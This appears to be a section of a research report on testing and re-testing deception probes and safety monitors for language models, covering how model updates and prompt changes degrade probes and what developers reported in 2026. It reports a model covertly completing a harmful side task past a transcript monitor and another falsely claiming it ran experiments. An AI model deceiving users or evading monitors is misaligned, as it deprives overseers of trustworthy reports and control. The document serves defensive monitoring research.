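When the probe does not flag a model, the chance that the model is deceptive falls by a little more than half. Asking the same model more questions may not lower it further, so the sample size for this claim is the number of models, and a developer needs many independently built ones. By the arithmetic used to certify a threshold, showing with 95% confidence that a probe misses at most 5% of deceptive models would take tests on 59 of them with no misses. A perfect record on the 13 that Cooney and colleagues built would show, with the same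 confidence, only that the miss rate is at most about 21%.

### When to test again

Changing any of Gao's eight details produces a new claim, so the contract also serves as a rule for when to re-test. Duan measured the effect of one such change, updating the model. Duan trained probes on two open models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, froze the probes, updated the models in ordinary ways and scored the same test cases again. The study covered 2,520 combinations of model, update, monitor, layer and training sample.

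Quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer digits, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of 840 combinations. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, did so in 43%. The result was the same whether the added parameters ran beside the model or were merged into it, so a developer should treat a model with added parameters as a new model. Fine-tuning a quantized model lowered AUROC by that much most often, in 54% of combinations. After each kind of fine-tuning, about one probe in seven had an AUROC below 0.70.

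The effect also depended on what the probe detected. The table covers all the updates together.

| Monitor | Median change in AUROC | Median change in detection at 1% false alarms | AUROC down by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57% |
| Harmful requests | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21% |
| Requests to refuse | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 8% |

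For high-stakes situations, AUROC hardly changed while detection at a low false-alarm rate fell by almost 12 points. A re-test that reports only AUROC could therefore miss most of the decline in performance.

The information had usually survived. Newly trained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance in a sample of 42 combinations. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It involves running the same prompts through the old and new models and fitting a map $A$ from the new activations to the old ones. The frozen probe then reads $A x'$, where $x'$ is the new activation. In a separate test, this repaired all 111 combinations that needed it. Recovering half the lost AUROC counted as a repair, which is a lenient criterion, but the probes for private information and harmful requests returned almost exactly to their original level. The evidence comes from two fairly small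 models, and none of the updates rewarded the model for evading the probe.

A probe also needs new tests in each new domain, even if it has already transferred well. Probes built from pairs of honest and dishonest instructions had generalised to models that concealed insider trading or underperformed on purpose. But *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that the same design, with its default instructions, did poorly across a more varied collection of deception datasets.

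Changing the system prompt can affect a monitor as much as changing the model. FAR.AI's cloud-promoting model could learn only from the system prompt whether it was talking to an enterprise customer or a free user, and the probe flagged hardly any of its denials to free users. Rewording the question that a developer appends for a probe to read also changes the monitor. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that rewording theirs changed AUROC by up to 0.33 on their smallest Qwen model, though by at most 0.06 on Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more.

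### What developers required in 2026

Developers have published the most detail about monitors that block misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. It describes a two-stage cyber safeguard like Fable 5's, in which the probe's output also counts towards the decision to block. When a request is blocked, an older model answers it on most interfaces, so a false alarm gives the user a weaker answer instead of none.

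Anthropic trained these safeguards on attacks from automated red teams and had both internal and outside testers test them. It found no jailbreak that it rated critical. It also set a wider safety margin than usual because the model is better at hacking, and accepts that this blocks some harmless work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes that model's cyber safeguards as about as robust as Fable 5.1's. Comparing each release with the previous one can catch a decline, but it cannot show that the earlier safeguards were good enough.

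In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that can pause a long-running agent and alert the user, who may let the agent continue. Before redeploying the agent, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal cases in which the model had taken misaligned actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of those actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low in severity. Replays are a sensible minimum, since a monitor should catch what has already gone wrong, but they cannot show how well it would catch new kinds of failure.

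Anthropic also tests whether a model can evade its monitors on purpose. In the Mythos 5.1 test closest to real deployment, the model had to complete a harmful side task without making a monitor that read its transcript suspicious. An automated search looked for the most effective instructions. The model succeeded in 22% of attempts without extended reasoning and in 13.9% with it. Here too, Anthropic used a predecessor as the standard. Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded in 15% of attempts against an earlier monitor, and Anthropic concluded that the new model was not significantly better at undermining oversight, although its success rate without extended reasoning was higher.

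For deception, the nearest thing to a safety case is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). One of the numbered claims in its argument is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Four supporting claims draw on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the way the models were trained and an assessment of their alignment. Readings of internal activations contribute only to the alignment assessment, so the argument doesn't depend on them alone.

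In the alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1, an investigating model examined transcripts using a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. In one transcript, Mythos 5.1 told a user that its new game strategy "wins decisively" in its runs. It had run nothing, and the autoencoder's descriptions of its activations referred to an invented experiment. People reviewed the findings, and Anthropic saw no sign of significant misalignment.

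Such readings can help explain a known problem. They are weak evidence that no hidden problem exists, because most of the transcripts had already been flagged as concerning, and Anthropic gives no error rate for the readings. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model. Since further training often makes probes unreliable, the finished model needs its own readings.

A similar gap appeared with Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's investigators linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic could estimate this with an intervention, such as suppressing the signal and repeating the audit.

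A developer also has to check that the monitor is running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. A monitor with a 90% detection rate that covers 80% of the traffic catches 72% of harmful requests if they are spread evenly, and fewer if attackers find the uncovered part. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, also from August 2026, Anthropic reports extending its offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

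### Objections

The most practical objection is the resources required. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* says safety monitoring at OpenAI adds 20% to computing during development, and calls this a severe tax on research. Probes account for little of such computing. Testing them takes more resources than running them, mainly because it requires labelled cases and skilled attackers. Duan's results suggest one way to economise on testing. A statistical model predicted which probes would fail after an update, using only information available beforehand. When there was time to re-test only 30% of the probes, choosing them by the model's ranking found up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler methods did. Duan recommends the ranking for deciding what to test first, not as a substitute for testing.

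A stronger objection is that these requirements cause delay, and running a model without a monitor is also risky. Hollinsworth and colleagues strongly recommend running probes on any potentially dangerous model now, although they expect false alarms to be a problem in practice. Under these requirements, a developer can start using a probe for review after three tests. While it runs, the developer can collect the harmless cases and adversarial attempts needed before the probe is used for blocking. It makes sense to delay only the decisions that depend on evidence not yet collected.

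Nobody has agreed how faithful a probe must be. Jain and Wallace already called the equivalent judgement about attention subjective, and Jacovi and Goldberg expected faithfulness to come in degrees. One can at least put probes on a common scale. Let $e$ be the size of an intervention's effect on behaviour, and compare the probe's direction with random directions and with the best direction that a search can find:

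$$r = \frac{e_{\text{probe}} - e_{\text{random}}}{e_{\text{best}} - e_{\text{random}}}$$

The invented probe scores $(3-2)/(40-2)$, or about 0.03. In the birth-year experiment of Emneby and colleagues, with the unchanged model as the zero point, the regularised probe scores about 0.90 and the unregularised one scores 0. This scale is a proposal, and the pass mark of one half is open to argument. The gap between 0.03 and 0.90 is wide enough that the exact pass mark would often not matter.

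The last objection is that with several layers of protection, no single one has to be good. This is largely right for catching individual cases. The invented probe catches 62% of false reports and the text classifier catches 45%. If each has a false alarm rate of 1%, the two together have a rate of at most 2%. Together they would catch 79% of false reports if their misses were independent, but the share could be as low as 62% if the probe already catches everything the classifier does.

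Shared failures, where several safeguards miss the same problem, are a greater danger in a safety case. A model that recognises a test may behave well in the audit and also give the probe nothing to detect, so both results may be reassuring for the same reason. A developer who relies on several safeguards should therefore plant harmful cases and report the proportion that every safeguard misses.
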